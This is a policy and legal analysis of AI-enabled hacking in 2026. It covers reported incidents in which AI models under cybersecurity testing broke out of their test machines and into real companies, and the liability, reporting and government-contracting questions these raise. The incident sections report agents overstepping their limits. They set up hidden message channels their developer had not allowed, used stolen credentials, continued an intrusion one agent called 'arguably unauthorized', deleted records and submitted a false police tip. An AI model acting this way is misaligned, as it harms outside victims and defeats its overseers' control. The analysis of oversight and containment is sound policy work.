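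The figure comes from 360's own announcements, which Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich reviewed for Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies Chinese cyber security. Benincasa said some of the claims might be exaggerated but thought the underlying ability was maturing. The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how severe the flaws are and how many the software makers have confirmed. The Office findings should be the easiest to check, because Microsoft publicly credits people who report flaws to it, though a credit would not prove that AI found the flaw. Chinese models also lagged well behind Mythos Preview at the time, which is another reason for caution.

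The text of the 2021 regulations does not go as far as Benincasa's claim that Chinese law forces researchers to disclose any flaw they find to security agencies. 360 did not make Office, so the two-day reporting duty does not clearly apply to it, and it may lawfully tell Microsoft about the flaw. But it may not warn Microsoft's foreign customers before the flaw is public, and Alibaba's suspension strongly suggests that a Chinese company should also tell the ministry.

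For AI tools that find software flaws, companies' agreements with China's Ministry of State Security may matter more than the regulations. If one company's agent did find nearly 1,000 flaws in a few months, as claimed, that is about half the number that all 151 partners of the ministry's vulnerability database must together supply in a year. A partner with such a tool could meet its yearly quota of 35 in days, and the ministry could then raise the quota.

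Qihoo 360 may not be quick to share its findings abroad. In 2017 its chief executive called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China", and described technology for finding and exploiting them automatically as an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a decisive weapon. Red Hat, an American software company, credited Qihoo 360 with 115 contributions before April 2017 and 22 over the next five years, although Scott and colleagues found no clear cause for the fall.

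## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models being tested broke into outside companies' computers. OpenAI disclosed the first case in July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed others by the end of September. Nobody at the AI companies ordered the break-ins, which complicates the use of hacking laws that depend on what a person intended. Most of the new AI safety laws probably didn't require the companies to report the break-ins.

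### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which requires a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The machines had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out through an unknown flaw in a program that supplied the machines with software packages.

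OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. Many copies of the model, working on separate tasks, found a way to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not allowed. They then searched online for the answers to the test. From about 10 July, they used exposed login details and other previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging system. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, repeated one of the exploits and made some private test data public.

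None of this improved the models' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers, but they had read that the grader would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued.

What OpenAI knew beforehand affects its liability. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package program, security staff opened an investigation. They closed one route, rebuilt the program and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Its staff made the connection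 on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July.

### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. All three happened during practice attacks built by Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

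- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

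On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. But in September it concluded that the models had accepted this far too readily. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness.

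Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, so errors in one supplier's tests affected two developers. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked other companies, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

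Britain's AI Security Institute also had problems when testing Mythos 5, but it had left the internet connected on purpose, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified them and judged the impact minimal. In July, Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police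 website for tips about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the phrase "gone rogue" because it shifts blame away from the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the machines. Their objection fits the Anthropic and Meta cases, where checking the connection would probably have prevented the break-ins. It applies less to OpenAI's case, where the models defeated an existing barrier. The law firm Lowenstein warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases as one failure would lead to the wrong remedies. Companies can close an open connection within hours, but nobody yet knows how to train a model so that it reliably doesn't try to get around such barriers.

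### Who intended the break-in?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without authorisation. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's case, they would read like an indictment that contained a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, CyberScoop).

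The substitution works because American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do at work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. An employee who wrote that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on would have had the necessary intent. Criminal courts don't recognise software as having a state of mind, so a prosecutor has to show that a person had the intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicted this difficulty months before the break-ins.

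Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not rely on the statute as it stands. The department's policy requires proof that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody there linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, more than a week after the agents got in.

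Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks that only the first company could say it did not know its models might behave this way, and that after several incidents a repeat would be at least "knowing". This argument is persuasive about carelessness but less so about intent, because a company can know that harm will happen without intending it, as carmakers know that some of their cars will be in fatal crashes.

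Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says that a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain" the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. A developer that repeated one of these tests on machines it knew to be online might come close to that, but recklessness alone would not be enough for the federal offence. Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some experts told the Associated Press that any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any of the companies.

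### The Federal Trade Commission and new statutes

Some of the people Johnson interviewed would rather use the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC could treat an agent's break-in as such a practice without having to prove that anyone intended it.

To prove unfairness, the FTC would still have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Hugging Face is a business, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data. The FTC would have a stronger case if the private data taken from Hugging Face belonged to ordinary users. To prove deception, it would need a misleading claim, such as a promise about how securely a company tests its models.

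The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though the article mentions fines. It normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The order itself might still be useful, since it can require specific security measures and outside assessments for up to 20 years.

Congress could also pass a new law, but Bailey doubts that rewriting the hacking statute for AI agents would help, because such laws are meant to apply to any technology. A new offense could not cover the 2026 break-ins, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

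A duty to contain models during tests would be easier to write than a new crime. The law could require a developer to check that test machines are isolated, watch what the models do and stop the test if one gets out. A regulator would then have to show only that the developer had skipped a step. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's public release, while the failure at OpenAI happened inside the company. The main obstacle is political, because the Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises, such as those in the September accord.

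### Negligence and the first lawsuit

A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would have to show that the AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Such harm becomes easier to foresee with each new incident.

Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers, with some hesitation, to somebody who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. American courts usually make the owner of a wild animal pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was properly locked. Nobody seems to have persuaded a court to apply this rule to an AI model, so a developer can still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. To do that, OpenAI would have to explain why it resumed the tests in July after its staff had seen agents online in May. It could reply that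 its security team had closed the route it knew about, and that nobody there had yet connected the agents with an attack on an outside company.

Negligence claims are also difficult, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and most of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent investigating and repairing it. Victims may also not know that they have a claim. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, but they would again have to show intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

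Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, *Media Monitor* reports, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued the company on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Axios). The suit combines two Californian laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Section 502 of the Penal Code applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January, stops a developer or user of AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

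LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Section 1714.46 rules out one defense but does not establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is probably why the complaint stresses what the company knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. OpenAI admits only that one team saw some of the activity, and says the team did not understand what it meant.

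LASST may lose before a judge considers any of this. Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, so LASST will have to show that another law entitles it to sue. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

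Suppose the example scanner follows a connection out of the hospital group's network and copies data from a supplier. The supplier could sue the firm that built the scanner, the hospital group that started it and perhaps the company that developed the model. In a California court, none could argue in its defence that the AI had acted by itself, and after the events of summer 2026 none could easily claim that the break-in was unforeseeable. The firm that built the scanner should therefore enforce the list of permitted addresses in the network settings as well as in the model's instructions. Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it had left the exercise, and another model might find a reason to ignore a written list.

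### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

The EU's AI Act probably comes closest to covering the Hugging Face break-in. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. The code lists cyber offence, such as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", among the systemic risks developers must assess.

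Under the act, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Under that wording, the break-in might not count unless the agents took personal data. But the code also gives developers five days to report a model's involvement in a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack. The agents ran code on dozens of another company's servers, which seems to qualify as such a breach.

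However, the act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the damage. The case for a report to the AI Office therefore depends mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and whose agents also took part but did less damage.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Four kinds of event qualify:

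- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

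Nobody has reported injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage, so only the last could apply. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software, and OpenAI did not design it to test whether agents would deceive their developer. The agents set up a hidden message channel and forged administrator credentials anyway. OpenAI could argue that they were only cheating on a test, which did not make a catastrophe more likely. But it has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, and a regulator could cite that in response. *Media Monitor* cites MIT Technology Review's conclusion that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident.

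New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definition as California's law. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had a broader one, which covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that version, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

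| Rule | Main duty | In force in July 2026? | Was the break-in reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Report a serious cyber breach within 5 days | Yes, though the EU could not impose fines until August | Probably, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part |
| California, SB 53 | Report within 15 days | Yes | Probably not, unless the agents' conduct counts as deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report within 72 hours | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force; the Californian doubts would apply |
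| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | No, starts in 2027 | Not yet in force; the Californian doubts would apply |

An annual audit would probably have missed agents that were active for about ten weeks. It might have found that the team that saw them in May had no good way to alert the team that investigated in July.

OpenAI announced the break-in within two days of its own alert, sooner than any of these laws would have required, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the company didn't disclose either case until outside researchers found them. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify under current laws.

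A better rule would require developers to report whenever a model under test enters a third party's system, even if no one is hurt. Anthropic's search shows that a developer can look for such cases. The rule should also require a second report some weeks later, since Anthropic revised its explanation of the cause within six weeks.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a related gap, because software makers must report a flaw only when a "malicious actor" has used it. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The duty to report began two months after the attack, so those companies did not have to decide whether an AI agent counts as a malicious actor.

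### Ten state bills without a safe harbour

The laws that could apply to a developer whose model escapes may also affect people who use models to test systems with permission. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined ten bills, none of which contains a safe harbour for this testing. Four have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

None of the bills makes researchers liable either. The worry is that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give them no reason to check whether the user has permission. The review calls this an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

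California and several other states address cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a tester directs each step clearly falls outside that description. The example scanner might run unsupervised overnight in a hospital, so only the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage clearly excludes it. Michigan's bill sets a higher threshold, more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but covers any attack that a model assisted.

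Connecticut handles authorised testing better than the other states. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, and that impairs data or a system. The scanner's work would therefore not count as a cyberattack, because the hospital group consented to it. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, but notes that it does not stop an AI company from treating an authorised test as misuse.

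A full safe harbour would be harder to design. A law that required AI companies to help anyone who claimed to have permission would also have required them to help the spies who posed as security testers in 2025. States could instead require large developers to let users prove they are authorised, and to give reasons when they refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI already run verification schemes, so the main effect would be to give rejected applicants a stated reason they could appeal against.

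### Leniency for the victims

On 13 November 2026 the federal AI task force said it would encourage regulators to be lenient with organisations hit by AI-powered attacks for at least 12 months, according to Uren (2026) in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*. The task force argued that AI had changed the risks so much that earlier standards for punishing a company after an attack "may be outdated". It also feared that strict enforcement would have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing", on which the government relies.

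Tom Uren, the author, agrees with this in the short term. He writes that it would be perverse to punish a company for security settings that were appropriate last year. But he also wants policy to push organisations to adapt, and suggests extending the leniency to give them more room to experiment with using AI to defend themselves.

Both arguments are sensible, though neither fits every victim. Britain's NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn exploited no new weaknesses. A company that ignored a fix for two years was careless by last year's standards too. Regulators could reasonably limit leniency to victims that kept up with basic repairs and reported quickly. The statement is also only encouragement, so a company that relies on it takes a risk.

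Uren's extension would matter most to organisations that hesitate to use tools like the example scanner. An American hospital that ran one on its own network might crash an old machine or expose some records, and then have to explain the test to a health regulator. If regulators promised to consider the purpose of such tests, more hospitals would probably try them. They would still need to keep the scanner inside their own networks, because suppliers could sue even if regulators were lenient.

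## Government hacking by private companies

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets selected American companies hack foreign criminal groups. The companies work under contract to the federal government, which must approve each operation in writing. Trump signed it three weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) does not mention artificial intelligence.

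American companies have long sold hacking tools and access to their government, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Nick Leiserson, a policy expert quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), thinks the change is that companies may now "do the operations" themselves. But a company that has been robbed still has no right to retaliate on its own authority. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, by the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026), compares the scheme to ordinary defence contracting.

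In its March cyber strategy, the Trump administration discussed giving companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. But National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross later denied any plan to enlist companies for attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*.

### How an operation gets approved

The memorandum allows two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, the company secretly collects information from a system it has no permission to enter. In a cyber effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system or the data on it. Copying the list of victims from a ransomware gang's server would be surveillance, and wiping the server would be an effects operation.

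The National Coordination Center, which grew out of a 2025 presidential order on immigration, runs the programme. It has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. An operation should go roughly like this:

1. The company passes checks on its staff, premises, skill and past operations, and signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract.
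2. Other businesses and public agencies tell the company about groups that threaten them. The company has to disclose these arrangements to the centre.
3. The company proposes an operation in a standard "package" that identifies the target.
4. Officials check whether the plan would interfere with work by the military, diplomats, spies or other police.
5. The directors review the package and send written approval and directions.
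6. The company carries out the operation and reports what it did.

It isn't clear whether both directors have to sign. One clause lets each director approve their own department's operations after coordinating with the other, but another requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every package.

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the detailed procedures. On 15 October the government was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). The administration does not appear to have published any procedures by early December, and it may never publish all of them, because parts must follow a classified annex. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027. Under the memorandum, they must send it to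 two White House officials rather than to Congress.

Leiserson doubts that the design can deliver both speed and coordination. Companies that act quickly may wreck an investigation just before the Justice Department brings charges. If they wait for every agency to check the plan, the government loses much of the speed it wanted from them.

### When a company has to stop

The directors may not approve an operation with "Critical Outcomes", meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the text does not settle whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

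The word "likely" here may leave out some serious risks. Criminals often work from machines they have hijacked, and one of those could belong to a hospital. If shutting down a gang's control server carried a one in ten chance of disabling equipment that patients depend on, that would be a terrible risk to take, but most people wouldn't call the harm likely.

If a company discovers that it has gone beyond the approved limits, it must stop, limit its use of what it collected and notify the centre. The memorandum's examples are hitting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer abroad that an American controls. A French clinic's server is not among them, but the duty would still apply if the server lay outside the approved limits. If the company believes that an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome, it must tell the centre immediately, but the memorandum does not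 expressly require it to stop.

Jason Kikta, another of the institute's panellists, objected that the protections for Americans cover accidents but not deliberate targeting. This is slightly unfair, because activity directed at an American needs a Justice Department review and "any necessary authorization, judicial or otherwise". But other laws, not the memorandum, determine which authorization is necessary.

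### Criminals, spies and the groups in between

A target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests. It must not belong to a foreign state's institutions or be "wholly operated" on a foreign state's orders. Officials assume a group passes this test unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

The memorandum's wording is narrower than CSIS's reading, which is that it forbids operations against state-associated groups. A Russian gang that spends most of its time on ransomware and sometimes steals documents for an intelligence service would still be a permitted target, even if clear intelligence proved its association with the state, because the state doesn't wholly direct it.

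Such mixtures are common. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to separate from the government. CSIS adds North Korean state hackers who steal to evade sanctions, Chinese state hackers who commit crimes on the side, and scam compounds in South-East Asia with suspected ties to local elites. Working out who controls a group can take months. The presumption saves that time, but it makes a company more likely to attack people who work for a foreign government, and that government more likely to respond.

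The company might then face retaliation itself. When the FBI disrupted a Chinese hacking network called Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded their opponent with traffic and stopped only when they learned that it was the FBI, according to *License to Hack?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A private company's name would probably not make them stop. Executives also worry about violence against their staff, since the administration counts Mexican drug cartels among transnational criminal organisations.

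Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told the institute that the memorandum also defines the crimes without clear limits. When asked whether companies could spy on foreign groups that try to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, but he hoped existing law would forbid it.

### The case for using companies

In September, Cairncross defended the programme in a speech, arguing that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime will benefit all Americans (Geller, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) similarly stresses the private sector's skill and innovation.

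There is a good case for letting private companies hack criminal groups on the government's behalf. By some estimates, cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, and prosecutors can rarely arrest people in countries that won't extradite them. A commentary in Lawfare estimates that hundreds of gangs operate without interference because Cyber Command concentrates on war-related threats. The commentary supports using private companies, but it calls the process for nominating targets "troublingly broad" because any state, local or tribal agency can nominate a group. It would limit nominations to agencies that deal with scams or cybercrime.

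Companies are probably more useful for some of this work than for the rest. Kikta called the idea that they could identify attackers better than the NSA "farcical". But they may well be faster at following stolen cryptocurrency or dismantling hundreds of fake investment sites. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. A mistaken seizure would be easier to reverse than wiping a server.

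### An agent that finds new targets

The only sentence in the memorandum that comes close to mentioning AI tells the centre to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". This concerns how officials run the programme. They could, for example, use software to sort proposals or check them for conflicts with other agencies, though a director would still have to approve each package in writing. No sentence permits, forbids or limits an operation in which an AI agent does the hacking, so, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out, the programme's scope does not exclude agents.

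Suppose the directors approve an operation to copy files from one server that a ransomware gang rents in Romania. The company's AI agent gets in and finds passwords for another server, a payment account and dozens of other machines. The gang rents some of these machines and has hijacked the rest from owners who don't know. The agent can try all the passwords within minutes.

If the package listed only one machine, the company needs new approval for each additional one. An agent that found a new machine every ten minutes would find 30 in five hours, about the time GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the British test network took. If the directors took one working day to approve each request, and the agent had to wait every time, the operation would last six weeks, and the gang would probably have moved by then.

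The directors could avoid the delay by approving operations against the gang as a whole. The memorandum may allow this, because it doesn't define "package". The agent would then make 30 unchecked decisions about which machines belonged to the gang. Officials would have given written approval after reviewing only the gang's name, not the computers that the company broke into.

A workable rule would fall between these two. The directors could let an agent follow connections to machines the gang rents through its own accounts, but only to copy data. The agent would need a person's approval before entering anyone else's machine or deleting anything. As with the example scanner, the company should enforce these limits in its network settings.

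The duty to stop is also weaker when an AI agent does the hacking, because the duty begins when the company "discovers" that something has gone wrong. If an agent entered an American's computer, the company might learn of it only weeks later, from the logs or from the owner. OpenAI was similarly slow to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

Criminals could also turn an agent against its operator. An agent reads the files it finds, and a gang could leave text on its server telling any visiting agent to attack a different address. Just Security lists exploitation by adversaries among the ways to lose control of such systems, along with misalignment and failures that arise when many agents work together. It proposes that the programme should:

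- test AI systems on realistic practice networks before using them;
- have senior officials certify each system, and notify Congress of their decisions;
- monitor the agents in real time;
- build in ways to restrain the agents or shut them down;
- keep logs that nobody can alter;
- restrict AI operations to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk;
- punish companies more heavily for negligence or breach of contract;
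- report to Congress whenever an AI operation exceeds its limits.

These are sensible precautions, and the first five would have helped in the accidental break-ins of 2026. But none of them determines when an agent needs a person's approval for a new target, so a certified, monitored agent with perfect logs could still enter 30 machines that no official had considered.

### What the agencies do themselves

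The government can use AI for hacking without contractors. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make AI models and related products available on classified systems. In June, according to reports cited by Just Security, Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's strongest hacking model while the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Civilian officials use Mythos for defence. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, to which CISA contributes, uses it to search for flaws.

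President Trump also issued a memorandum in June on AI in the national security enterprise. The published text of the August memorandum does not mention the June memorandum or make its terms part of the companies' contracts, so contractors cannot learn from the August text what, if anything, the June memorandum would require of an AI agent they use for the government.

### Does federal approval protect a company?

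Section 1030(f) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The memorandum seems to rely on this exemption. It puts every operation under federal control in the hope that a company's hacking will count as the government's own.

No court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a private company. Cooper and Chertoff explain that courts have had little reason to consider its scope. When federal investigators dismantle a network of hijacked computers, they usually get a court's permission first or work with police in the countries concerned.

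The memorandum does not promise companies immunity from federal prosecution, although Crowell & Moring describes it as purporting to give them that. It requires everyone to comply with the hacking statute, and it ends by saying that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Bailey stressed that a president cannot override a statute with a memorandum. In practice, the Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute a company for following the department's own written directions. A company that goes beyond those directions is at greater risk.

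| Who might act against the company | What may protect it | Where the protection is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors | The exemption in section 1030(f) | It may not cover contractors, or anything outside the approval |
| State prosecutors | The immunity of federal officers, from *In re Neagle* (1890) | It may not extend to private companies |
| Victims who sue in the United States | Contractors' immunity for acts that the government ordered | The Supreme Court recently refused it for acts that the government had not specifically ordered or authorised, in *Hencely v. Fluor* |
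| Prosecutors and victims in the target's country | Nothing in the memorandum | The host country's own law applies |

An AI agent makes the first three protections less reliable, because all three depend on the company staying within its instructions. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that evades its limits or human oversight is by definition acting outside government supervision. The company could then lose its legal protection and its bond because of a decision that no employee made.

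The American government cannot waive another country's criminal law. If the gang's server were in Germany, a company that bypassed its security could be committing an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code. Approval from an official in Washington would probably not count as permission there, so an employee who took part might risk arrest when travelling abroad. The memorandum requires the programme to respect America's international obligations and the State Department to help coordinate operations, but it does not require anyone to ask the host country first.

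Companies could also lose powers they already have. American law lets network providers take certain steps to protect themselves, but Bailey explained that they may not use these powers on the government's behalf, because that would get around constitutional limits on searches. In his view, the companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection". In October, Bailey predicted in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026) that large companies would stay away. Smaller specialists with fewer foreign offices have less to lose abroad, but they may also have less money to compensate people whose computers they damage.

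CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for the first year and then reconsider. That would attract companies but remove much of their reason to watch their agents carefully. Congress could instead protect only acts covered by a written approval and have the government compensate innocent people whose systems a company damages.

### If the scanner's maker joined

The example scanner does some of what the programme needs. It can probe a gang's server, find a flaw and write an exploit, but its maker would have to add ways to avoid detection and copy data. The maker would also need a record of past operations, and tests that hospitals commissioned might not be enough.

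The European hospital group would have reason to object. Crowell & Moring advise customers to ask their security suppliers whether they plan to apply, because a gang that wanted revenge on a supplier might attack its customers. The group might also worry about the flaws the scanner finds in the hospital's software. The scanner's maker could use such a flaw in an operation, and the published memorandum does not require it to tell the software's developer or submit the flaw to the government's process for deciding whether to disclose it. The group's contract should forbid the scanner's maker to use findings from the hospital for anything beyond its work for the group.

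### The Pall Mall Process

States have also tried to agree on how they should buy and use hacking tools and services. After years of scandals over spyware, Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 with governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. In Paris in April 2025, it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments endorsed, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The US State Department said soon afterwards that the United States would sign too. Israel, the home of NSO Group, was not an original signatory.

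The code has four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Governments that endorse it agree to control their own use of commercial hacking tools by law, to consider a supplier's conduct before buying, and to use export controls and other measures against irresponsible sellers. The process also covers hacking as a service, so it is relevant to a government that pays a company to break into systems for it. The code cannot be enforced in court, and a state that ignores it risks little more than damage to its reputation.

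The code does not appear to contain a specific rule on AI, but its principle of precision still applies to AI agents, because governments are supposed to avoid tools that cause indiscriminate or unintended harm. A government would find it hard to defend an approval that named only a gang and let the agent choose the machines, and much easier to defend one that listed the machines and kept a person in charge of additions. The signatories could add this standard to the code without waiting for a treaty, and it would apply equally to spyware companies that add AI agents to the products they sell to police.
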